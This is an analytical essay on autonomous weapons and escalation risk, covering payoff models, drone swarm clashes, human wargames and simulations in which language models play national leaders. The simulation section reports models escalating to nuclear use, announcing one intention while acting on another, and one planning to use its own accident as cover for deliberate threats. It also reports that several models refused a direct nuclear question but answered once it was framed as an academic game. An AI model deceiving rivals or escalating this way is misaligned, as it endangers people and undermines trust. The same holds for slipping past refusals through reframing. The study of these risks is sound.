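If the first state thinks its rival will keep approval with probability *p*, keeping approval is worth 3*p* on average, and automating is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Keeping approval is therefore at least as good when 3*p* ≥ *p* + 1, or when *p* is at least 50 per cent. Both states would prefer that they both keep approval, but each will automate if it trusts the other too little.

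If the payoff for automating alone rises from 2 to 4, automating is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. This is more than the 3*p* a state expects from not automating, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore automate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither automated.

The trust needed to keep approval rises quickly as the value of automating alone, *T*, approaches 3. When *T* is below 3, keeping approval makes sense only if *p*, the probability that the other side also keeps it, is at least 1/(4 − *T*). That minimum is 67 per cent when *T* is 2.5 and 91 per cent when *T* is 2.9.

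If the payoff is 2, a government can keep its rival from automating by convincing it that human approval will stay in place. If the payoff is 4, this doesn't work, because a reassured rival gains even more by automating. Only a penalty for cheating would help, and that requires monitoring, which is very difficult for software.

Statements like Work's suggest the lower payoff, since they present American automation as a response to automation by other countries. But a government that intended to automate anyway would have good reason to say the same thing. The conduct of armies at war suggests the higher payoff. In Ukraine, jamming makes autonomous guidance useful whether or not the enemy has it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) expects the pressure of large-scale combat between the United States and China to override any limits the two had set themselves.

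Automating alone also has drawbacks that lower its payoff. Horowitz points out that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and autonomous weapons could attack their own side faster than anyone could stop them. These drawbacks matter most in peacetime, when there is time to be careful, and in nuclear forces, where a mistake would be worst. The payoff of 2 is therefore more plausible in those cases, while the payoff of 4 is more plausible in a conventional war with heavy jamming. In a crisis, a government might have to switch from one calculation to the other within days.

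### Mistaking a machine's action for a leader's decision

If a patrol drone fires on a foreign coastguard ship because its software has misclassified the ship's radar, the ship's government sees the damage but not the cause. It may assume that a leader gave the order and retaliate for a decision nobody made. Assuming a malfunction is also risky, because letting a deliberate attack pass may invite another. A claim of malfunction from the drone's owner proves little, since the owner would probably make it whether or not the attack was deliberate.

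Software can also misread human signals. A captain might turn his ship away slowly to show restraint without appearing to flee, relying on another officer to notice. A program that checks only whether the ship is within range would miss the signal. RAND, an American think tank, concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

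People may also trust their own machines too much. Horowitz expects that early users of a new technology will tend to overrate it and stop looking for errors, while later users may distrust it even after it has improved. If he is right, the danger of a misreading is greatest soon after an army fields a new system, when its rivals also know least about how the system behaves.

### Clashes faster than people can intervene

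Altmann and Sauer imagine two opposing drone swarms deployed close to each other in a crisis. Each has to react to signs of an attack within a split second or risk being destroyed before it can respond. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, or a sudden turn by one drone, could set off an exchange of fire. Neither side can test beforehand how its software would interact with the enemy's.

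Errors that are rare for a single drone become common across many drones. If each drone wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 hours, two swarms with 200 drones between them will produce a false alarm every 50 hours on average. If a drone responds by firing, the other swarm then has a real attack to react to.

Altmann and Sauer compare this with markets. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed computer trading helped to bring down American share prices until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can impose such a halt on two hostile armies, as an exchange can on all its traders.

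The comparison has limits, because a clash between swarms ends when the drones run out of ammunition, and leaders would usually decide what came next. CNAS acknowledges that few major wars have begun with an accidental encounter. It still thinks the risk is rising between the United States and China, partly because both militaries rely on missiles that do the most damage if fired first. Commanders who thought a skirmish was the start of a larger attack might have little time to check whether they were right.

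### Wargames with human players

RAND's wargame was set in a future in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all deployed many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, published a move-by-move account of the game in 2020.

In a wargame, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could not see the purpose, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at the US and Japanese fleets. The fleets withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side was considering an attack on Chinese aircraft carriers when the game ended.

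In RAND's wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' degree of autonomy to signal resolve. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, and China was closer to the riskier one.

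The safer arrangement put the United States and Japan at a disadvantage because it left them reacting to China's moves. This supports a low payoff, in the two-player example, for being the only side to keep human approval. But the side that relied mainly on human decisions made the move that caused the first deaths. Human control did not prevent escalation once people lost patience with actions they didn't understand.

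*Algorithmic Stability*, a later experiment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, randomly assigned 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, to two groups. Both groups advised a fictional nuclear power in a crisis with a nuclear rival, over three rounds that moved from a dispute to strikes on their early-warning radars. One group received an estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told that these were unknown.

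In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60 per cent of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic, economic and military. According to the study's summary, ignorance of a rival's algorithms made escalation more likely only after fighting had begun.

CSIS took the first-round result as evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory. The experiment does not quite test that idea, because both groups faced a rival that might be using AI. It was also too small to detect a sizeable effect reliably. With about 15 players in each group, two percentages near 50 would have to differ by roughly 36 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

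### Simulations with language models

Researchers have also put language models in the role of national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method of the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, the same kind of model ran all eight countries for 14 simulated days, starting with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted it.

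Lamparth, Schneider, Trinkunas and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 107 human experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an automatic weapon misfires. They found considerable agreement between the models and the experts, but also differences. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced the models tested.

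*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer simulation with three newer models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

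At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did in 95 per cent of games. These actions are signalling, not nuclear use, and the next table gives the share of games in which each model went further.

| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Crossed the threshold for strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
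| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation replaced its choice with a more extreme one. Payne built such accidents into the simulation, and 86 per cent of games had at least one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, so it looked deliberate to the rival. This is the misreading described above, and the models sometimes tried to exploit it. One planned to use its own accident as cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

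GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one, though Payne cautions that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of other features of the scenarios. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, and nuclear moves led the rival to de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time.

These results are a good reason to test such a model under time pressure before relying on it for advice in a crisis. They are weak evidence about how governments would act, because a model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed and Payne's games were contests with a winner. Payne also told the models what kind of leader to play, including a risk-tolerant one. The software that guides a drone to a truck is a different kind of program from these models.

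Whether a language model will answer a question about using nuclear weapons can depend on how the question is framed. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same nuclear decision in different languages. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side had nuclear weapons and using them eliminated the opponent, so the model faced no risk of retaliation.

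Human players are closer to real officials than AI players are, but they also know that nobody will die, and they don't have to answer to voters, rivals or generals. A few dozen experienced Americans cannot stand in for the Chinese or Russian leadership. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, has published a call for researchers to calibrate AI players and run games many times before drawing conclusions. Games are more useful for discovering how misunderstandings such as the one-ship blockade could arise than for estimating how often they would.

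### Can autonomy steady a crisis?

No crew members die when a drone is shot down, so a government can more easily decide not to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested this in *Game of Drones* with 28 people who had military experience, divided into seven teams. All seven teams learned that a hostile state had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over friendly territory. Four teams were told that it was a drone, and three that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died.

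No team that lost a drone responded with force. They preferred diplomatic protests, armed escorts for later flights or a higher state of alert. All three teams that lost a crew planned airstrikes, and most also sent troops into enemy territory to recover the bodies. Seven teams are too few for statistics, but the restraint after drone losses matches what happened in June 2019, when President Trump called off a strike on Iran for shooting down an American surveillance drone. He said the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

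This is good evidence that uncrewed aircraft can limit retaliation. However, the drone in the experiment was a Predator, which people fly remotely, so the result is not evidence about autonomy. The experiment also did not measure how often drones cause incidents. Governments may be more willing to send drones than pilots into disputed airspace, and more willing to shoot them down. In RAND's wargame, attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed safe to China, but they led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

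Horowitz suggests that AI might also give leaders more time to think, if it could reliably recognise a missile launch sooner. He adds that armed forces test their systems and dislike losing control of them, so the most frightening scenarios assume that they will act against their own habits. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, similarly sees a great deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

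Better defences could also help. In the two-player example, a state that keeps approval while its rival automates gets 0. If jammers, nets and interceptors raised that to 0.5, the state would need to be only 33 per cent sure, instead of 50 per cent, that its rival was keeping approval. If they raised it to 1, the state would never do better by automating. But the fastest defences are automatic too. Armies are also developing swarms partly to overwhelm defences, which steady a crisis only while they can stop the attacks.

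### What differing rules add

Many of these dangers would exist even if every government had the same policy on human control, because they come from speed and unreliable software. The table separates them from the danger that arises when policies differ or are unknown.

| Danger | With identical, known rules | Added by differing or unclear rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to automate | Present, since either side may cheat | More doubt about what a rival's promise means |
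| Misreading an action | Present, since any machine can malfunction | Each side may judge the other's attack by its own rules |
| Clashes too fast for people | Greatest if both sides automate | Little, and one slower side may act as a brake |

A small doubt about wording can change a decision. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that its rival will keep its promise of "human control", but sees a 30 per cent chance that the rival uses the phrase for weapons that need no approval. The chance that the rival requires approval is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. With the original payoffs, this is just low enough that automating becomes the better choice, even if the rival has changed nothing.

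Beliefs about regime type can have the same effect. If Western officials assume that authoritarian rivals will automate, they have a reason to automate first. However, there is no good evidence that China requires less human control than the United States. Chinese officials who read American doctrine could reason the same way. Horowitz lists regime type among the factors that could shape how AI affects stability, but gives more weight to a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

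Differences in human control also make states more likely to misread each other. An officer whose forces need approval for every strike will tend to assume that a person approved any strike against them. In RAND's game, the two sides relied on machines in opposite ways, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes the escalation to that contrast. Researchers would have to repeat the game with both sides using the same mix of humans and machines to confirm this. The CSIS experiment came closer to testing the effect of uncertainty, which seemed to matter only after fighting had begun.

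Clashes between swarms require automated forces on both sides, and Altmann and Sauer do not expect the same escalation against an opponent without autonomous weapons. If two governments agreed on an equally permissive rule, they would end their disagreement but make this danger worse. A shared definition would therefore mainly remove doubts, and only a restrictive rule would slow the machines down.

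### Hotlines, markings and rules for encounters

A hotline is too slow to stop an exchange of fire that lasts seconds, but it may help leaders prevent the next one. An official can say that a drone malfunctioned and that his government has grounded the rest. His counterpart cannot check the software, but can see whether the other drones land. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could work this way if both sides answered it. CNAS found in 2024 that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military links, and seemed to treat them as a reward for good behaviour. If that has not changed, Beijing may not answer during a crisis.

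CNAS also proposed standard signals for uncrewed craft, including one to show that the owner has lost control, which could keep the other side from mistaking a runaway drone for an attack. Markings that show whether a craft is operating autonomously are less promising. An owner can change the mode without changing the marking, and an opponent who knew that no person was watching might try to provoke or trick the software. Switching on an "autonomous" light might also look like a threat, since RAND's players used autonomy settings to show resolve.

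Rules for encounters between drones are easier to check than rules on human control, because radar can measure how close a drone comes but not who is controlling it. Greater distance also leaves more time to respond. Two drones flying toward each other, each at 200 metres a second, close a gap of 20 kilometres in 50 seconds and one of 100 kilometres in just over four minutes. The longer gap might give an officer time to call a superior.

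The obvious model is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. It made collisions and near-collisions between their navies rarer and less severe, although Soviet ships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s. The United States and China already have agreements on safety at sea and in the air, and CNAS proposes extending them to uncrewed craft. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which governments would share information about the learning systems they deploy.

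Agreements of this kind cannot restrain a government that wants a confrontation. Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones despite the existing rules. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, but their troops still fought there in 2020. The agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns.

The most effective rules would also be the hardest for states to accept. Altmann and Sauer considered keeping swarms apart altogether and forbidding autonomous attacks on nuclear forces, but thought that any state with such weapons would lose too much military capability. CNAS suggests narrower limits, including zones closed to armed uncrewed craft and a promise not to put nuclear weapons on them.

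States can take some precautions without an agreement. Participants in a tabletop exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their drones even if China refused them, or accepted and then ignored them (Breaking Defense, 2024). A drone that keeps its distance gives its own commanders more time to decide, whatever the other side does.
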